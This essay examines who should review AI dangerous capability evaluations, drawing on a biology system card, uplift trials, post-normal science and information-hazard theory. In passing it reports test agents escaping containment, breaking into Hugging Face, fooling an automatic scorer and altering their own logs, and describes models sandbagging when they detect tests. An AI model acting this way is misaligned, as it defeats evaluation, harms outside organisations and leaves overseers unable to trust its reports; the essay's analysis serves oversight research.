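# Who Should Be Allowed to Scrutinize Dangerous Capability Evaluations of AI

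## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what there is to check

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks get most of the attention. The companies that develop the models run most of these tests themselves before a release and publish a summary in a document called a system card. The results influence whether a developer releases a model, who may use it and what safeguards it has. Several developers have set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. They use the evaluations to judge whether a model has reached one.

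If a developer gets that judgement wrong, people who had no part in it may be harmed, and they see only a summary of the evidence. Some of the secrecy is justified because test material can help an attacker. People therefore disagree about who should check these tests and how much they should see. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an evaluation consists of and where it can go wrong.

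CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A model can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. Its explanation may still matter a good deal to a state that already has them.

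### Kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of problems and counts the correct answers, which makes models easy to compare. A question set measures what a model knows, but not what a person could do with that knowledge over weeks of exchanges with the model.

In expert probing, usually called red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate its responses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) objects that these exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely say what the same specialists could have done with a search engine instead.

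In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a goal, tools and a computer environment, and lets it work alone, sometimes for many hours. These tasks are closer to real work than a quiz is. They also need secure containment, because a model that is good at hacking may escape the test environment.

Uplift trials measure people. Some participants work on a task with the model and others work without it. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio:

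U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. They also want a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything. Such trials take months, and developers have usually released newer models by the time the results are in.

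### One biology evaluation, from scenario to release

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable has safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos lacks them and shows what the underlying model can do. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons describes the evaluations in enough detail for a reader to follow them step by step.

A dangerous capability evaluation begins with threat scenarios. Under the one that Anthropic labels CB-1, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Under CB-2, a model substitutes for the scarce world-class experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. A reviewer can ask whether these are the right scenarios and whether their wording has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon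 filters off* reports that the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In the system card for the preceding model, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the version without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, yet placed it below CB-2. Mythos 5 may well have met the earlier threshold, and a reviewer would not discover this by checking scores.

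A reviewer can next check whether each test represents the danger people fear. For CB-1, Anthropic used long agent tasks in virology, a question set called the Virology Capabilities Test, and a test of whether the model can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it ran two design and prediction tasks on unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. It also used expert red teaming and a planning exercise. Anthropic has doubts about the DNA test and plans to drop it because the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would.

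Reviewers can also check elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Ordinary models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like inability in the scores. Anthropic therefore ran the red teaming and the CB-1 tests largely on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse. The snapshot still refused occasionally. Anthropic also suspects that it showed certain weaknesses in scientific judgement more strongly than the final model does, and those weaknesses are Anthropic's grounds for placing the model below CB-2. Anthropic says the final model readily shows similar weaknesses, but concedes a modest loss of confidence. A reviewer with access to the final model could test directly how strongly it shows them.

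Reviewers can also question how much effort is allowed for each attempt. In one of the Dyno tasks, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool time and a budget of one million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and asks Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows.

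The scores are less precise than they look. Mythos 5.1 reached 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the notable level. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 0.221, and on the DNA test it met all the criteria for one of ten targets. But Anthropic had recently updated the software behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and the update reversed the order of two older models. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 before the update and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 afterwards. Anthropic does not regard these changes as meaningful, which is probably right, but then a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between models means little too. The human ratings are even rougher. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist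 and one gave it a zero.

A reviewer would probably find most to dispute in how Anthropic interpreted the results. On the Dyno task with the two-hour limit, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches top performers in the US labour market. In the planning exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results could support the view that AI is starting to replace scarce expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, giving more weight to the red teamers' reports that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user supplied, wrote over-optimistic plans and sometimes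 misreported published findings.

Based on the public evidence, *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with that judgement, but objects that the judgement relies too heavily on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts. It also finds no sign that Anthropic let any third party assess the chemical and biological findings before release, although outsiders had received a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

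The last step is the release decision. As a precaution, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities without claiming to have proved it, and kept the wider biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the reviewer's task becomes checking whether the filters, access controls and protection against theft work. Anthropic rates the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible.

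### How a test can miss a danger

A false negative is a result that misses a dangerous ability the model has. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field it is worse than a false alarm, and that evaluators should reverse the usual habits of behavioural science. They propose that researchers decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A researcher who wants to claim safety would have to show that the effect lies within stated bounds, not just report "no significant difference".

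Weak elicitation is the most common reason an evaluation understates what a model can do. Poor prompts, missing tools or too little computing power all lower a score, and a more patient attacker may get more out of the model than the tester did.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. A model may recognise from an artificial set-up that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, because the model can recognise those too. A reviewer can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, repeat the task in a more realistic setting, or train the model briefly on the task and see whether the score jumps. A published score is not enough for any of these checks. The reviewer needs at least the transcripts and, for some checks, access to the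 model itself.

### A trial that two readers can read differently

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. They got safety training and a short course in using AI, but no protocols or help. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

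The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), giving an uplift ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

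Some informed readers will find this reassuring, because unfiltered models from the leading companies did not increase the number of participants who finished, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Even the top of the range is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect.

Another will point out how little the trial could have detected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that more time might have produced more finishers. Two in five people in that group never uploaded an image to the model, and an attacker would presumably try harder. The models also date from mid-2025.

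The disagreement is sharper because AI has helped novices on tasks done outside the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Either hands-on work is a barrier that text does little to lower, or the laboratory trial was too small and short to show the benefit.

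The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models do not have a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models. How reassuring that is depends on how much uplift is too much, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on that. The question is partly one of values, so more statistics would not settle it. A reviewer might also want to know that two funders each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though neither had authority over the trial's design. One of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

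### July 2026: outsiders and the developer's word

Outsiders could at least dispute what the biology card reported. In July 2026 they had much less to work with. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself but could not tell whose models were responsible, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it went to the police without knowing. The public did not know either until July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

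At first, outsiders had little to go on beyond the two companies' short statements. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes former insiders who wanted more, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who asked for a detailed transcript. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on July 29. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as more technical than OpenAI's later report, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders still depended mainly on OpenAI to learn what had happened inside OpenAI. On August 26, OpenAI published a full report, alongside an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

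OpenAI first wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the August report, as Forlini summarises it, dates the internal alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and concedes that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI had also explained the break-in as a search for the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents altered the records of their own actions, so a reviewer who takes logs at face value could be misled.

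METR and Redwood could correct the account because OpenAI let them investigate, on its own terms. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that three researchers had six days for the work. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and they relied on another OpenAI model, itself involved in the incident, to read much of the material because there was so much of it. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, although the activity had begun in May.

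The computer scientist Thorsten Holz made the general point that August in a *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?* OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting it, but adds that outside their laboratories "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened." This slightly overstates the difficulty of discovery, since Hugging Face did notice that someone had broken in, although it could not find out whose test it had become part of.

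### Running an evaluation and reviewing one

Outside scrutiny can mean two different jobs. An evaluator runs tests, which involves choosing the tasks, trying to bring out the model's abilities and recording what happens. A reviewer checks whether an evaluation supports the conclusion drawn from it. This sometimes means repeating a test or adding a new one, but a reviewer can also check a lot by reading. In its 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research. METR read the argument together with non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

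Someone who reads an evaluation's records can spot a threshold that was moved, an expert panel with only three members, or a conclusion the data don't support. They are much less likely to spot an ability that the original testers failed to bring out, because there is no record of an ability that never appeared in the test. Finding one requires access to the model, enough computing power, and a secure test environment.

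## The case for extended peer review, and its limits

In ordinary peer review, specialists check the work of others in their field. Extended peer review adds people from outside the field, including those with a stake in the decision the work will inform. The idea comes from environmental policy. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that ordinary review is not good enough for some problems of risk, and that the evidence gets worse when only specialists may judge it. They had pollution, industrial hazards and climate change in mind. Whether their argument also holds for tests of AI models depends on how closely those tests resemble such problems.

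### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz called their subject post-normal science. The name plays on the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the puzzle-solving that researchers do while nobody doubts the basic rules of their field. They drew a diagram with two axes to show when puzzle-solving is no longer enough. One axis, systems uncertainties, represents how poorly people understand a complex situation as a whole. The other, decision stakes, covers all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the parties have in the outcome.

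The diagram has three zones, which spread outwards from the corner where both values are low:

- **Applied science** covers problems with low uncertainty and low stakes. The uncertainty is technical: numbers are inexact, and standard routines such as statistics can deal with that.
- **Professional consultancy** covers problems where the reliability of the data or theories is in doubt, so a practitioner has to use judgement, as a doctor or an engineer does. Two competent safety engineers may analyse the same plant and reach different conclusions, and Funtowicz and Ravetz think such disagreement healthy.
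- **Post-normal science** covers problems where uncertainty borders on ignorance, or where the parties want conflicting things and a great deal depends on the outcome.

On the diagram, a high value on either axis is enough to put a problem in the post-normal zone, so a problem with well-understood facts can still be post-normal if the stakes are high enough. This is easy to miss because the article's best-known line describes issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent", which sounds as if all four conditions must hold.

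Review widens from zone to zone because there is more to check. In pure research, reviewers look mainly at the process, and only a fellow specialist can tell what a report leaves unsaid. In applied science, users also judge the product, which they can do without following every step. A consultant's clients have a say as well, although they lack the consultant's training, and a lot depends on the person they hired. In post-normal science, the purpose of the work is also open to question, and everyone with a stake in the issue joins the review, forming what Funtowicz and Ravetz call the extended peer community.

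Funtowicz and Ravetz expect outsiders to improve the evidence, and they say their case does not rest on a general wish for more democracy. People who live with a hazard notice its symptoms early and have good reason to test official reassurances. For example, local residents were the first to spot the pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease. Outsiders also bring what Funtowicz and Ravetz call extended facts, which include anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. Hugging Face's records of the July 2026 attack on its own systems are similar, since they gave the public evidence that did not come from the developer.

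Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that extended peer communities often lack money, training and skill in dialogue, and that some participants will ignore any evidence against their case. They do not dispute the authority of qualified scientists within accepted fields. They had also devised a notation, NUSAP, to show non-specialists how far to trust a number.

One passage that fits AI developers particularly well describes a business or state agency that pays for applied research and may keep the results as "corporate know-how". If the results bear on public policy, people start to fight over confidentiality, which can raise the decision stakes even when the science is simple. The fight becomes a dispute about political power and the citizen's right to know, and journalists, lawyers and pressure groups join the peer community. By this reasoning, a developer can turn a routine measurement into a post-normal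 issue by refusing to show it to anyone. This can happen even when the motives for secrecy are good, because people who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the developer is withholding a recipe for a weapon or an embarrassing result.

### Capability evaluations against the four conditions

Some of the uncertainty in dangerous capability evaluations is routine. Repeat testing and error bars can deal with small shifts in score, like the ones that followed Anthropic's software update. Uncertainty about elicitation is harder to resolve, because two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model has shown the most it can do. It is harder still to support the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because nobody can list everything a determined user might get it to do, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for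 AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem.

A failed test therefore leaves more uncertainty than a successful one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test, reviewers can be fairly sure that it has that ability, and checking the result is close to routine. If it fails, they still don't know whether someone else could have made it succeed.

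Values are in dispute over thresholds and the burden of proof, though not over how to count correct answers. Hong and colleagues noted that there is no consensus on how much uplift is too much. Funtowicz and Ravetz observe that a regulator will handle the same pollution problem differently depending on whether a process counts as safe until proved dangerous or dangerous until proved safe. Anthropic faced that choice, which statistics could not have settled, when it decided as a precaution to treat Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities.

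The stakes are high when testing leading models that might help someone make a biological weapon. For a small model well behind those anyone can already download, the test result changes little. The stakes are also unevenly spread. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that a rare accident may matter less to a manufacturer than to its customers, especially where liability law is lax. An AI developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people an attack would hurt have nothing to do with the company.

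**Are decisions urgent?** This condition fits least well, because a developer chooses its own release date. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's example of rising seas, governments cannot set the timetable and must start planning long before the facts are known. Speed brings a developer advantages in funding, hiring and market position, as Navaie notes, but the company could still wait for a longer trial. A reviewer should probably check any claim that a release is urgent. An escape like the one in July 2026 is different, since the people responding to it cannot choose when to act.

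A single evaluation can thus contain work from all three zones:

| Part of the evaluation | Main uncertainty | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a question set | Inexact numbers | Applied science |
| Judging whether the tasks and the elicitation were good enough | Unreliable methods | Professional consultancy |
| Concluding that the model is safe enough to release | Possible ignorance, and disagreement about acceptable risk | Post-normal science |

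The table simplifies the case where a release depends on a score, because even an exact score is then part of a high-stakes decision. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer that routine work stays routine, but a wider community sets the problem and judges the solution. A statistician still checks the error bars, but more people should have a say in whether they are narrow enough to justify the release.

The case for widening the review is therefore strong for the leading models and weak for minor ones. But under this rule a high score on either axis is enough to justify a wider review, and almost any contested technology scores high on one of them. The rule can be used to decide when to widen a review, but not how far to widen it or what each new reviewer is competent to judge.

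### How far should review extend?

The strongest rival account starts from that gap. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, distinguish two problems. The Problem of Legitimacy is that the public will not accept technical decisions handed down by certified experts. They think their field has solved it, at least in theory, by showing that useful knowledge exists outside the certified professions. The Problem of Extension is how far participation should then go. Without a limit, the line between experts and everyone else disappears, and nobody can explain why a virologist's opinion about a virus should count for more than a passer-by's.

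Collins and Evans propose sorting people by what they can do, whether or not they hold a certificate. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to do the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise (their working paper sometimes says "interactive") knows enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work, but not enough to do it. Sociologists who spend years among physicists often reach this level.

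Collins and Evans's main example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land, and government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Other scholars had read this as proof of "lay expertise", but Collins and Evans object that the farmers were a small group of specialists without formal qualifications, not lay people.

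A thought experiment separates the farmers' knowledge from their interest in the outcome. Suppose that, just before the disaster, London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. Most of the stake in the sheep would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would have kept all of their knowledge. The farmers would therefore still have belonged in the technical discussion, and the financiers would not.

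The same reasoning applies to eminent scientists outside their own field, who Collins and Evans argue have no more technical authority there than any other citizen. This matters for biology evaluations, which require knowledge of both biology and machine learning. A professor of machine learning cannot judge whether a virus protocol would work, and a virologist may not know whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a bad prompt. Collins and Evans add that two groups of experts can combine their knowledge as long as one side has interactional expertise in the other's field, so a review team needs at least one person who can discuss the work competently with both.

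They also describe cases where a wider audience made matters worse. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the type it used for spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel additive meant to reduce fires, and the aircraft burned. Television viewers were invited to conclude that the flasks were safe, and most newspapers reported that the additive had failed. Specialists could see that neither conclusion followed. The electricity board had removed the wagon's wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. The airliner had hit the ground harder than planned, and some passengers could have escaped the fire. A reader of Anthropic's system card could make a similar mistake. Mythos 5.1 beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but that does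 not mean a novice with the model could do a virologist's job.

Even so, viewers seem to have distrusted the electricity board's chairman when he told them that the test should convince anybody. Collins and Evans use the term "discrimination" for the ability to judge a claim by whether it is consistent, whether it suits the speaker suspiciously well, and whether the speaker has been reliable before. A reader who knows no biology could use this ability to notice that a developer had reworded a threshold its model might otherwise have met.

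Collins and Evans concede that real disputes are usually still about legitimacy, with certified experts making pronouncements behind closed doors. Capability evaluations today fit that description better than they fit one of too many unqualified reviewers. Their account is most useful for identifying people whom a developer has no good technical reason to exclude, such as a laboratory technician who has spent years growing cells but has no doctorate.

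### Who decides who the experts are?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, replied in the same journal with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She objected to treating expertise as something an analyst can identify before the political argument begins. In her view, institutions help to create experts, because whoever frames the question also determines whose skills are relevant to it. Her *Technologies of Humility* asks policy-makers to pay attention to how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how gains and losses are distributed, and how people learn from experience. But she also warns, in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that more knowledge and more voices do not automatically produce good decisions and often produce confusion.

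The objection is a strong one for capability evaluations because the field is so new. A developer that writes the threat scenarios also decides which experts it needs. It will call in virologists if the scenario is a novice following a protocol, but it would need people who know how laboratories screen and supervise their staff if the scenario is a disgruntled laboratory employee. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields deserve a place in a discussion, only about who is competent within a field. Jasanoff seems more convincing on that point. Once a scenario is fixed, though, people who know how to grow viruses should judge whether a given protocol would produce a live one.

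Wynne (2008) was not persuaded either. He counts Collins and Evans, who had reinterpreted his study of farmers, among the scholars who misread his work, and asks whether public disputes over technical issues are about knowledge at all, or about what people care about and what the issue means to them. *Post-normal institutional identities* (Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli, 2017) cites an EU-funded study on genetically modified crops in which food safety was not prominent among citizens' concerns. People asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies. More evidence that the food was safe would not have answered these questions. Similarly, a flawless biology evaluation of an AI model might not satisfy the public if people want to know who decided that the model should exist.

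The controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine suggests a limit to extended peer review. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) give their own side of the dispute in *Virtual diversity revisited*. In the 1990s, many British parents came to believe that the vaccine had caused their children's autism. Countries that adopted the vaccine had seen no detectable rise in autism, and symptoms that appear shortly after an injection are no evidence of a link, however terrible to witness. Some scholars nonetheless took the parents' side. According to Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, Wynne and Ravetz both said that the parents were asking relevant questions that others were unreasonably dismissing. Collins and colleagues blame the revolt against the vaccine for later measles epidemics.

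It is hard to imagine a greater stake than those parents had. It entitled them to ask the question and get a proper answer, which is compatible with what Ravetz reportedly said, but it did not help them judge a claim about cause and effect. Funtowicz and Ravetz's original theory would be safer if it distinguished more clearly between the right to an answer and the ability to judge a claim.

### When extended review goes badly

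Farrell (2011), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, doubts that anyone can choose whether to extend a review. Farrell borrows Ravetz's 1971 distinction between criteria of adequacy, used to judge whether a piece of science is right, and criteria of value, used to judge what is worth studying and whether the result is useful. In post-normal conditions the two merge, and people who would normally judge only usefulness also judge correctness. This happens whether or not anyone plans it, so the practical question is how well it is done.

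Two of Farrell's cases left out the people most affected. The German city of Bitterfeld, a centre of the chemical industry, had about 200 million litres of contaminated groundwater. Scientists could not reliably predict what the contamination would do, and they had no organised dialogue with residents. Officials chose to leave part of the city uncleaned and to rezone homes for industrial use. In 2006 Farrell saw a bedsheet outside one of the houses with a message asking the authorities to let the people there stay.

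In 2006 and 2007, the Tanzanian government evicted more than 400 herding families from the Usangu plains to protect wetlands that feed a shrinking river. Cattle were damaging the wetlands, but researchers could not say which of several causes was drying up the river. Rice farms and hydroelectric dams also took water from the system, and cutting back either would have been politically difficult. Because the government had framed the problem as wetland protection, evicting the herders could look like a technical measure.

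AI developers may already be close to this. The executives who approve a release have to judge both whether the tests are good enough and whether the remaining risk is worth taking, so in Farrell's terms they are already applying both kinds of criteria. Outsiders who ask for a say are asking to join an extended review that is already under way.

### Checking claims and setting purposes

A workable distinction survives these disputes. People need the relevant skill to check a technical claim, but anyone with a stake in the outcome is entitled to a say over what the evaluation is for and how much risk is acceptable, even without technical skill. Many people have only the skill or only the stake, and some have both.

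In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, skilled reviewers can check the random assignment, the blind grading and the statistics. They cannot use biology to decide whether society should tolerate a doubling of novices' success, because that depends on how much people value the model's benefits and fear an attack. A virologist's preferences about this deserve no more weight than anyone else's.

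Collins and Evans also help to show which technical questions more research could settle. They use "Golem science" to mean science that is unsettled but on which specialists should eventually agree. Whether a particular model helps novices in the laboratory is such a question, because a larger trial could answer it. "Reflexive historical science" concerns a unique course of events that people's own choices will change. Whether releasing a model will lead to an attack fits this category, because it depends on what attackers, defenders and governments do next, and no trial is likely to settle it. The more a release decision depends on such forecasts, the weaker the case for leaving it to technical reviewers.

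The distinction blurs in the design of a test. When researchers choose the smallest effect worth detecting, they are making a statistical choice that also determines how much danger the trial is allowed to miss. If people with a stake are consulted only after the results are in, someone else has already made that choice for them. They need a say when the developer writes its scenarios and thresholds, and again when it decides on release.

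Collins and Evans also point out that a stakeholder can vote, answer a survey or send a proxy such as a solicitor, but nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. This difference matters when evidence is confidential, because a city that fears an attack could appoint a biologist to examine evidence that its residents must not see. The biologist would report whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, and the residents would still have a say in whether the risk is acceptable.

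### What the 1993 article leaves out

Funtowicz and Ravetz never consider that showing evidence to more people might itself cause harm. They do mention a different kind of drawback to openness. Once people with AIDS had a voice in research, scientists found it harder to run trials in which some patients unknowingly went without treatment. They discuss confidentiality as a matter of intellectual property and political power, and they list official information published unofficially among the useful things that outsiders bring.

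The omission makes sense for the hazards they had in mind. Residents who learn what is in their groundwater can protect themselves, and no one learns a new way to poison it from the measurements. A transcript from a biology evaluation, however, may contain information that both a reviewer and an attacker need.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument therefore supports giving more people a part in the judgement, but it does not show that all of them should see all the evidence. Anyone who wants to share a particular item widely has to argue separately that the extra scrutiny is worth the extra danger. This limit gives developers little reason to keep people out of the debate, though, because people can discuss how much risk they will accept without seeing a virus protocol. And if secrecy raises the stakes, as Funtowicz and Ravetz argue, then the more evidence a developer withholds, the more it matters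 that someone the public trusts has examined it.

Navaie's paper, published in July 2026, applies post-normal science to AI safety research. It proposes a code of eight principles, with public audits, community critique and red-team exercises as ways to bring in extended peers. Even skilled outside checking seems to be rare. Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping capable systems' aims acceptable to people) and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

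Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for dangerous information: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee would have to justify each restriction in writing, describing who could misuse the material, how much harm might follow, what safeguards are feasible, which level applies and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log, and outsiders could appeal. This would be a clear improvement on letting developers decide privately, although nobody has yet tested it in practice. The committee would have to include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist, all chosen for their skill. Navaie reserves no seat for the people at risk, even though the committee would be weighing their safety against their ability to challenge the evidence.

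## What could leak, and whom it would help

Funtowicz and Ravetz left out the danger of showing evidence to more people, which varies greatly with the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for this danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers both the genetic sequence of a deadly virus and an embarrassing fact about a company. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not show that anyone should keep it secret, and Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms he catalogues against the benefits of openness.

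Some of Bostrom's distinctions are useful for evaluations. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes a well-prepared person only needs to know that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has many options and limited time, so a list of the most promising ones helps even if every item is in a library. Clumsy attempts at concealment can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

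### The materials of an evaluation

The table lists eight kinds of material that could leak. The entries are rough judgements, because much depends on how capable the model is and what the test found.

| Material | Who gains from a leak | How long the harm lasts | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Attackers choosing a model; rival developers | Until better models are common | No, but the harm is usually small |
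| Threat scenario | Attackers short of ideas | Years, if the scenario is not obvious | No |
| Test questions | Developers who want a higher score; attackers, if the questions contain hazardous detail | Until evaluators replace the test; much longer for hazardous detail | New questions repair the test but not the leak of hazardous detail |
| Transcripts | Attackers who lack the knowledge in the answers | Possibly decades in biology; often months for a software flaw | Rarely in biology; often in software |
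| Elicitation methods | People with access to the same model; rival developers | Perhaps one or two generations of models | Only in part |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Anyone who can use the model | Until the developer fixes them | Usually, if the developer still controls the model |
| Model without refusals | Whoever has access | As long as the access lasts, plus whatever the person learned | The developer can end the access but cannot take back the answers |
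| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | States, criminals and rival developers | As long as the model is better than what anyone can download | No |

Developers already publish many headline results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts material from biology evaluations into what developers should publish, share within trusted networks or keep private. It puts overall scores and risk levels in the public tier. The main exception is a result that would lead attackers to a particular model with an unfixed weakness. The tiers are not strict rules. The brief says the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay out of public view, yet the Forum helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who published a good deal about their design.

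The Forum would share fully specified threat scenarios only within trusted networks, and would keep the most severe ones mostly private. The public can still learn a lot from a less detailed version. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives a made-up example in which a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen, and laboratory technique is a major barrier. That scenario is detailed enough for readers to argue with, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

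Transcripts are harder to classify because one file can contain several hazards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, and the software that evaluators build around a model to improve its performance. How long the harm lasts depends mostly on the subject. A company can patch a flaw in its software, although some owners of old equipment never install the patch. Information about a pathogen can stay dangerous for longer, because human biology can't be patched and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

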